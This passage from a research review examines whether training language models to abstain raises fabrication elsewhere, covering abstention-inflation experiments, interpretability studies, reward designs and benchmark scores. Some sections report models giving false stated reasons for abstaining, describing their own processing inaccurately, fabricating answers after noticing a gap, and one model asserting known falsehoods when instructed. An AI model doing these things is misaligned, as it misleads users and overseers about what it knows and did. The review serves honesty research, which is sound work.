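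The same team varied only the requested length. In GPT-4o's biographies, 94.5% of the claims were correct at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500 words. For descriptions of other subjects, the figures were 98.1% and 96.9%. If the number of claims grew in proportion to the length, the longer biographies contained almost nine times as many false claims as the shorter ones.

Two further experiments suggest why. GPT-4o was 2 to 3 points less accurate when it wrote 400 words on one part of a person's life than when it divided 400 words between two parts, which fits the team's explanation that the model runs out of reliable facts. A long preceding text was not the cause, because the accuracy of a 200-word section on someone's career hardly changed when the section before it grew from 100 to 400 words.

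These findings are compatible with the satire test because a short limit mostly removes obscure details that the model is likely to get wrong in a biography, but can remove the correction in a reply to a question with a false premise. A fair test of brevity would therefore need both kinds of prompt.

The largest reported benefit of brevity is less convincing. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) found that asking four larger models for brief replies raised their accuracy from about 40% to 66%. But Hakim tested this on only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because small models did better on them than large ones. The large models had done unusually badly on those problems, so almost any change of wording might have helped. A control prompt that changed the wording without asking for brevity would have shown how much of the gain came from shorter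 replies.

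## Evidence from model internals and from the reasons models give

An abstention can contain a false statement that isn't counted as a wrong answer, as when a model denied that Julius Caesar and Mark Antony had children. Replies such as "this question has no answer" or "the text doesn't say" are false if the question does have an answer, whereas "I don't know" is a claim only about the model. Abstention training could therefore add false statements of this kind while appearing to remove errors.

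Honesty scores do not detect this problem. Yang and colleagues' prudence score gives credit for an abstention whatever reason the model states. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) counts every abstention or hedge as "restraint". Some of its questions concern obscure facts that Şenol and colleagues expected models not to know, but they did not check this for each model. A model that knew such a fact and said that no one could know it would still get credit. Şenol and colleagues make no claim about what models know internally, so checking whether an abstention is accurate requires other evidence.

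### An "Unknown" option on logic questions

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, researchers gave three models 1,000 logic questions, each asking whether a statement was true or false given a list of facts. They then repeated the questions with "Unknown" as a third possible answer, although every question had a definite answer. They also added the option to 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The averages for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were:

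| Questions | "Unknown" allowed | Right | Wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | No | 79.4% | 20.6% | – |
| True or false | Yes | 59.5% | 6.0% | 34.5% |
| Multiple choice | No | 84.5% | 15.5% | – |
| Multiple choice | Yes | 83.3% | 14.4% | 2.3% |

The researchers call this "Abstention Inflation". On the true-or-false questions, the "Unknown" option lowered the share of right answers by about 20 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by about 15. Whether the models became more truthful depends on what "Unknown" means. If it means that the model couldn't solve the problem, false answers fell from 20.6% to 6.0%. If it means that the facts don't determine the answer, every "Unknown" was itself false, and false answers nearly doubled to 40.5%.

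The prompts favoured the second meaning, because they asked whether the statement was true, false or undetermined ("uncertain" in one dataset). The models' explanations for abstaining also favoured it. The researchers let the models answer either that the problem had been too difficult and they had given up, or that it was objectively unanswerable. The models chose "unanswerable" in 94.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

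Those explanations were all false, but they are hard to interpret because the models had to choose from fixed options. No option let them report that they had looked for a proof and failed to find one, which would be some reason to think none existed. Blaming the question was also consistent with their previous answer, that it was undetermined. The result shows that the models were wrong about the questions, but it does not show that they could tell they had the answers and denied it.

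### Could the models have answered?

When the researchers removed the option and asked about the abandoned questions again, the models got 66.1% right. Since guessing would get half of them right, this does not mean that the models knew two thirds of the answers. If a model knows a share α and guesses the rest:

0.661 = α + (1 − α)/2, so α ≈ 0.32

By this estimate, the models could answer about a third of the questions they had declined to answer. The share ranged from 5% to 67% across models and datasets. It was lowest for GPT-5.4-nano on the harder dataset. That model also abstained most often there (on 69.4% of questions), so many of those abstentions may have reflected real difficulty.

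The second request also included a hint to pay more attention and that the problem could be solved by reasoning. Some of the right answers may therefore come from a second attempt in which the model kept looking for a proof because of this hint.

The researchers also replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". This changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. They conclude that the extra option triggers abstention whatever its label. But the instructions still mentioned "undetermined" statements, so a model could have inferred what the new word meant.

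The multiple-choice results also suggest that the models aren't drawn to extra options in general. On difficult logic questions with four options, they got only 51% to 73% right before "Unknown" was added, yet they chose it only 4% to 7% of the time. An exam question with four answers implies that one of them is correct, whereas a list of facts may leave a statement undetermined. Relabelling the true-or-false answers as A, B and C made little difference, so the option's meaning probably matters more than its appearance.

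The models made many errors, but their abstentions were still informative: they chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of a further 600 questions on which it was the correct answer, compared with 34.5% of the answerable ones. The exact rates may not apply to the public versions of these models, because the researchers used privately hosted versions that they say performed very differently.

### Reasoning and layers

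The researchers argue that the models often reach the right answer and then override it. To test this, they used a separate language model to judge which conclusion each written chain of reasoning supported. Among the abstentions, 40.6% of the chains supported the right answer and 37.4% supported the opposite one. These figures are close to chance, as the researchers acknowledge, so they do not show that the models had found the answers.

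In one of their examples, the premises imply that Jack is human and that he is either a human or a phone, so the statement that Jack is an iPhone is false if "either" excludes being both. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned only that the premises didn't require Jack to be an iPhone, and answered "Uncertain". The researchers count this as reasoning that reached "False". But showing that a statement doesn't follow from the premises doesn't show that it is false, so "Uncertain" was a fair summary of the model's incomplete argument.

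They looked for the override inside three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A technique called the logit lens turns the model's internal state after each layer into probabilities for the next word, as if the later layers did not exist. The researchers used it to calculate:

log P("Unknown") − log [P("Proved") + P("Disproved")]

This figure is the log-odds of "Unknown" against the two definite answers, so each increase of 0.7 doubles the odds. Adding the option to the prompt raised it mainly in the last eight of 33 layers.

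| Version of Olmo 3 | Average rise in the last eight layers | Rise in the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.9 | 11.7 |
| After reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The researchers attribute Abstention Inflation mainly to supervised fine-tuning. However, the original prompt allowed only "Proved" or "Disproved", so any model that follows instructions should give "Unknown" a higher probability once the prompt permits it. Supervised fine-tuning teaches models to follow instructions, which could explain much of the difference. The researchers did not measure whether the middle layers favoured the correct answer, so the experiment shows where "Unknown" becomes more likely, but not whether it displaces an answer the model has already found.

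They also compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 at four sizes. In the two smaller sizes, tuning raised both accuracy and false abstention. On the harder logic dataset, each point of accuracy gained came with about 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra false abstention. In the two larger sizes, the gap in abstention between pretrained and tuned models nearly closed, partly because the larger pretrained models abstained more often than the smaller ones. Since instruction tuning changes many behaviours at once, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of abstention examples.

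### Where the stated reasons come from

Lim and colleagues show how a model can give a false reason for abstaining. They subtracted a model's average internal activity on answerable questions from its average on unanswerable ones, then added the result to its activity on an answerable question. They did this separately for three types of unanswerable question, which were questions with missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and questions with false premises.

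In one example, the model was given a passage in which a network called the vBNS installed a fast link in February 1999. The question was what the network installed that year. With the missing-evidence signal, the model replied that the text had no information about such a link. With the maths signal, it replied that the question was too vague, and with the false-premise signal, that there was not enough information and the question seemed to be a trick. The passage was the same each time, so the change in the model's activity determined which excuse it gave.

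Training might have a similar effect. A model trained on thousands of responses such as "the passage does not say" could repeat that response when the passage does contain the answer, and so make a false claim about the text. Responding "I don't know" would avoid that false claim. Lim and colleagues did not test this because they did no fine-tuning.

A model's stated reason is also a poor guide to whether its abstention was justified. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examined 44 abstentions by models trained with different penalties for wrong answers. Models trained with a low penalty mostly suggested that they could solve the problem with more time, while those trained with a high penalty more often said that the problem was difficult. The reasons were similar whether the model had avoided an error or skipped a problem that other models often solved.

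Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit. When researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school. A model's reason for abstaining could likewise be an explanation learned from people rather than a description of its own processing.

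### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

The reverse failure is closer to the usual meaning of fabrication: a model identifies a question as unanswerable but answers it anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) illustrates this with a problem that asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call and gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the initial rate. When Qwen3 models attempt the problem, their reasoning often mentions that the initial rate is missing, but they then assume one and give an exact price.

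Li and Gu tested the 4-billion-parameter version on 404 unanswerable questions in maths, history and science. Its reasoning identified the problem in nearly four fifths of the questions, but it still gave an unsupported answer to 42.7% of those. They blame earlier training that rewarded final answers, but did not test that explanation.

They then trained the model on the payphone problem alone. A frozen copy of the model received the problem with an instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain. The model being trained wrote replies without that instruction, and training moved its predictions towards the copy's at every token. After ten updates, the model answered anyway in 4.5% of the cases where it recognised a gap, down from 42.7%.

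This experiment includes a control model trained in the same way, but on a payphone problem with the missing sentence restored. The table shows the models' results on the 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions.

| Model and training problem | Unanswerable: correctly abstained | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Answerable: wrong or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, none | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
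| 4B, complete problem | 45.8% | 90.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| 4B, incomplete problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| 8B, none | 47.8% | 92.1% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| 8B, incomplete problem | 85.9% | 89.1% | 2.6% | 8.3% |

The 4-billion-parameter model that learned to abstain gave wrong or unfinished replies to 33 of the 340 answerable questions, the same number as the control. The training's only measurable side effect on those questions was 11 false abstentions. For problems with definite answers, this is good evidence against the claim that training a model to abstain increases fabrication elsewhere, although equal totals can hide changes on individual questions. The test did not include long factual answers, where a model might invent details that nobody asked for.

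Li and Gu also trained a simple classifier to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using the original model's internal activity. Given one problem of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly about 96% of the time, and it did equally well on the trained model. Training therefore changed how the model responded to a missing premise but not its ability to detect one.

### Recognition and safety refusal

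*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) found a similar gap between recognition and behaviour on impossible maths and programming questions. Asked for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, one model answered 0. In 11 models, a single pattern of internal activity separated impossible from answerable questions before the model wrote anything. Given a random pair with one question of each kind, the pattern correctly indicated which was impossible about 94% of the time.

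This pattern had little in common with the one associated with safety refusal (average cosine similarity 0.087). The similarity was also low in pretrained models, so safety training probably did not create the separation. The result depends on first removing the patterns common to answerable questions, such as topic and format. Without that step, the average similarity was 0.24, and one case reached 0.78.

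If the two signals are mostly separate, training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not necessarily change how well it declines impossible questions. One 2025 study found that some model components contribute to both refusals and false answers, but it tested how edits for truthfulness affect refusal, not whether refusal training increases fabrication.

### Components that commit or abstain

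Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components that decide whether a model answers. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score, and they used those scores to define a margin:

margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

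A positive margin means the model favours answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. On one unanswerable question the margin was 3.25, which made the leading answer token about 26 times as probable as the leading abstention token.

Each component of the model adds to or subtracts from the margin. Nguyen and colleagues gave every component an adjustable gate and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then applied pressure to open or close all the gates and kept the components whose gates resisted, about 5% of the components in a typical model. Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the earlier effect.

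The researchers tested this account by strengthening each group up to threefold. Judged by the sign of the margin, the average error rates were:

| Components strengthened | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Those favouring abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Those favouring an answer | 41.8% | 21.0% |

If this account is right and abstention training strengthens the late components, the training should lead to fewer fabricated answers to unanswerable questions and more false abstentions, contrary to the claim that it increases fabrication elsewhere.

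Fine-tuning might still increase fabrication if it damaged the components that favour answering, which seem to help a model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When Nguyen and colleagues removed these components, the models unexpectedly answered more often. Of the decisions the researchers checked, 31.7% changed from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% changed the other way. The researchers did not fine-tune the models, and they excluded wrong answers to answerable questions, so their experiments do not show whether abstention training causes such damage.

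### When a familiar name switches off abstention

Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, has a group of internal features that are active by default and lead it to reply that it lacks enough information. Familiar subjects, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activate other features that suppress this response and allow the model to answer. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" does not trigger the suppression, so the model declines to name his sport. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

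The same error can occur without intervention. Claude may recognise a name but have no other information about the person, and the recognition alone can switch off the default response. Claude then makes up a plausible answer.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes a related mechanism in Gemma 2 2B. Features in the pretrained model distinguish known from unknown names, and the same features affect whether the chat version abstains. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat model decline almost every question. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced abstentions and, in one example, produced a fabrication. Chat training therefore seems to have used a distinction the model had already learned.

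Neither finding predicts that more abstention training will generally increase fabrication. Strengthening the default "can't answer" response should make fabrication rarer and false abstention more common. Fabrication could increase if training also strengthened the suppression of that default. Suppose developers notice that a model declines too many questions about famous scientists, and add hundreds of answered examples. Those examples, rather than the abstentions, might teach the model to answer whenever it recognises a scientist's name, and so to invent a university for one it has barely encountered.

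This would fit the finding in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that refusal training works poorly on errors that come from familiar associations. But Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of a model's processing, even on short prompts, and the researchers did not compare Claude before and after abstention training. A direct test would make that comparison on names the model recognises but knows little about, and would measure how strongly recognition suppresses abstention and how often the model invents an answer.

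## Reinforcement learning and comparisons of released models

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own answers instead of giving it target answers to copy, so its effect on abstention depends on the score for "I don't know". Models answer more unanswerable questions after training that never rewards abstention, and usually fewer after training that rewards it.

### Training that never rewards abstention

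In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt allowed the reply "I don't know", but that reply never earned a point, because all the problems had answers and only correct answers scored. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of scoring for models' guessing.

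After this training, the models declined far fewer unanswerable questions, more than 80% fewer in some cases. One test problem described consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and gave the average of the rest after someone erased one, but left out the starting number. A model trained this way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares training with and without these problems.

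| Model | Unanswerable maths problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | MATH-500 correct | AMC 2023 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

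The harm came from leaving abstention out of the reward, contrary to the claim that abstention training causes fabrication. The benefit also extended to factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?", although all the training problems were mathematical.

However, the researchers used only the unanswerable questions from that factual test, so a model that abstained on everything except maths would have scored 100%. They also did not separate abstentions from errors among the lost maths answers. The largest losses were on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, so a drop of 8 points is about three problems.

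The right share of unanswerable problems varied between models. The smallest model learned to abstain reliably only when these problems made up 30% of the training set. At 50%, the average maths accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B fell from about 55% to 45%. Some of the unanswerable problems were also faulty. A language model had written them by altering real problems, and two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 13% of the alterations had not worked as intended. Any altered problem that still had an answer would have trained models to abstain when they should have answered.

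### Abstention at successive stages of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a user asks how much of a drug prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram to give a dog, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Any reply that avoids a direct answer counts as an abstention, including a request for the weight. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A language model judged the replies and was right in 88% of the cases that people checked.

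The researchers tested Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a version after each training stage. Abstention generally increased during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then decreased during reinforcement learning on maths and instruction-following. But on questions with missing details, like the one about the dog, abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore also make a model answer when it should not.

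Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in maths and science. Their developers used supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by other models, although this figure is often linked to reinforcement learning. Both supervised fine-tuning of this kind and reinforcement learning may use problems that nearly always have an answer.

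When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved but its abstention rate stayed flat or declined. The written reasoning often expressed doubt before a confident final answer, as in Li and Gu's payphone problem.

### Setting the price of "I don't know"

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a variable reward r for abstaining. If the model is right with probability p, answering has the higher expected reward when:

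p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2

With r = −0.5 the threshold is 25%, which is the success rate of a blind guess among four options. With r = 0.3 it is 65%. The researchers trained two models on four-option medical exam questions, with these results:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
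| Before training | – | 45% / 49% / 7% | 65% / 27% / 7% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Both models abstained more as the reward rose, as expected from Kang and colleagues' reward test. Granite, the less knowledgeable model, stopped answering altogether at a reward of 0.3. Qwen's error rate on the questions it attempted fell from 29% to 18% at the same reward. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

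Granite almost never abstained on open-ended maths before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues therefore first taught it to abstain by supervised fine-tuning. One version replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", and the other used R-Tuning, which replaced about 60%.

| Training | Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate per attempt |
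|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% | 54% | 0% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning only | −0.25 | 66% | 34% | 0% | 34% |
| Random abstentions first | −0.5 | 35% | 26% | 39% | 43% |
| R-Tuning first | −0.5 | 21% | 34% | 44% | 61% |
| R-Tuning first | −0.95 | 25% | 69% | 5% | 73% |

In the last row, a model that had learned to abstain ended up with more wrong answers than it started with, but this may not support the claim. The second stage probably undid most of the abstention, because a reward of −0.95 for abstaining makes answering worthwhile at any confidence above 2.5%. The model also seems to have become worse at maths, since it answered nearly everything and got only 25% right.

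Reinforcement learning alone improved the model's maths, so the supervised stage probably caused the decline. Jha and colleagues attribute it to the high share of abstentions in that stage. The form of the answers might also matter, so a control with true answers in the supervised stage could have tested their explanation. If the answers contained no working, the decline could resemble the drop in maths scores after short-answer training in the InstructReplay experiments.

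*Honesty over Accuracy* has a cleaner comparison, because its models differ only in the penalty for a wrong answer. Correct answers earn 1 point, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −λ, so answering pays when the model's confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). For Qwen3.5 4B on hard maths problems, the results were:

| Penalty λ | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate per attempt |
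|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 4.2% |

A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers nearly in half and lowered right answers by one percentage point. The heavier penalty removed fewer additional errors and reduced right answers far more.

Results for a smaller model trained on logic puzzles also depended on when it was tested. With λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles after 80 training steps but on only 10% after 300, while still abstaining on nearly all the harder ones. A developer who stopped at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty had ruined the model. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

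### Errors outside the trained task

These results come from the same kinds of questions the models were trained on. *Honesty over Accuracy* also reports that models trained on one set of medical exam questions showed the same trade-off on another set, but that task is similar to the training task.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tested a wider range of questions in *Abstain-R1*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B first on examples and then by reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. Declining an unanswerable problem earned 0.3 points, plus 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On answerable problems, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. Abstaining on an answerable problem therefore scored lower than answering it wrongly, which should have encouraged the model to guess whenever it classified a problem as answerable.

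Their main test, Abstain-Test, covers several subjects that also appeared in the first training stage. Abstain-QA is a multiple-choice test that was not used in training. The shares of wrong answers below are 100% minus the published shares of right answers and abstentions.

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | False abstentions | Error rate per attempt | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
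| Abstain-Test, original | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 39.9% | 9.4% |
| Abstain-Test, trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% | 32.2% | 4.4% |
| Abstain-Test, Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 28.1% | 68.1% |
| Abstain-QA, original | 52.9% | 31.8% | 15.3% | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| Abstain-QA, Abstain-R1 | 53.3% | 29.9% | 16.8% | 35.9% | 40.1% |

Abstain-R1 made fewer errors than the control (second row), both per question and per attempt. Its share of right answers was also about 10 points lower, so roughly half of its extra abstentions replaced right answers. On the unseen test, both error rates were slightly lower than the original model's. That comparison has no control, but it shows no sign of extra fabrication.

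Longer answers are a harder test of the claim. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on short and long answers together. For short answers, a model earned 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. A long answer earned 1 point only if a language model found every claim in it supported, and answers that said little lost points. The training data did not include SimpleQA or the biographies.

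| Measure | Qwen3 4B, before → after | MiMo 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, errors per question | 70.6% → 13.0% | 51.1% → 14.2% |
| SimpleQA, errors per attempt | 96% → 88% | 96% → 87% |
| False claims per biography | 11.8 → 1.9 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| True claims per biography | 4.8 → 6.1 | 3.8 → 3.1 |

Most of the improvement on SimpleQA came from abstaining, because the models still got most of their attempts wrong. The biographies also improved. They became shorter, and Qwen declined to write roughly 30% of them, but its average number of true claims rose. Because the models were trained directly on long answers, this experiment can't show whether abstention learned on short questions transfers to long ones. It does show that a model can be trained on both at once without inventing more in its long answers.

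In a separate run, only half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When Wang, Yang and colleagues removed this instruction from all the test prompts, the model declined none of the unanswerable questions. A developer who always tests with the instruction would miss this. The result shows that abstention didn't transfer to prompts without the instruction, but it isn't evidence that training increased fabrication, because there are no results from the original model on the same prompts.

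### What released models do

In November 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Claude models led because they gave few wrong answers to questions they couldn't answer correctly, while OpenAI's and xAI's models did well because they answered more questions correctly. Even the leading models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

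The benchmark's "hallucination rate", like MedMemoryBench's, is calculated over all responses that are not fully correct, including abstentions. The 2026 figures below come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026), a blog post that quotes the benchmark's results.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | September 2026 |
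| GPT-5.5 | 86% | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | June 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% | June 2026 |

A model can know a lot and still have a high rate. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding false answers. GPT-6 Astra was more cautious than GPT-5.6 Sol, with a far lower rate and no loss of accuracy. If the two were equally accurate, Astra gave about 45% fewer wrong answers and must have had a lower error rate per attempt.

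In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from *AA-Omniscience*, so older scores are not comparable with those on the new version. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly. If it abstains on the remaining 9%, about 13% of its attempted answers are wrong.

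Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, so they answer at most 4% of all questions incorrectly. Their error rate per attempt could exceed Fable 5.2's only if they answered fewer than about 21% of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, is next at 8%. A very small model can score well on this measure by abstaining on most of the questions it can't answer, no matter how many there are.

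Some system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, allow comparisons between versions. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right and more wrong answers, with a slightly lower net score. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knew to be false when instructed to and when it judged the harm to be low. If abstention on one task encouraged falsehoods on another, one would expect the version that abstains less to be less willing to assert false claims, but it was more willing.

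A model can also be accurate and abstain often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It had the highest share of correct answers on a factual test called SimpleQA Verified (70.2%). It also had the lowest share of wrong answers on a difficult multilingual test (12.1%), partly because it tended to answer that it was unsure.

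Comparing results across tests gives little support to the claim either. Opus 4.8 has a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience, and it also fabricated far less in PhantomFill's strict form. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and GPT-5.5 fabricated almost nothing in PhantomFill's prose replies despite its 86% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience's factual questions.

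A model's willingness to abstain also depends on the test. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, researchers gave 11 leading models maths, medical and science questions and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which was up to 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence, so the models would often have scored higher by abstaining on everything.

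### Why these comparisons cannot isolate a cause

Differences in knowledge alone can make abstention and error appear linked. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. The first knows 70 of the answers and the second knows 30. Each guesses on a fifth of the questions it can't answer, and every guess is wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate per attempt | Hallucination rate |
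|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 70 answers | 70 | 6 | 24 | 8% | 20% |
| Knows 30 answers | 30 | 14 | 56 | 32% | 20% |

The second model abstains more than twice as often and makes four times as many errors per attempt, although both models are equally inclined to guess. A ranking of released models could show this pattern even if abstention training had no side effects. The hallucination rate handles this example correctly, but it can compare models on different questions, because it covers only the questions each model does not answer correctly. For a more knowledgeable model, these tend to be different questions, perhaps about subjects on which it has misleading partial knowledge.

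Developers also change many things between releases, including the pretraining data, the size of the model, the reward and the amount of reasoning. They seldom disclose how many abstentions they trained on or how heavily they penalized wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra may give fewer false answers than GPT-5.6 Sol because of a new penalty, better knowledge of its own limits or something unrelated to abstention. Comparing versions saved before and after each training stage, like those of Tülu 3, narrows down the cause, but one stage still combines many kinds of data.
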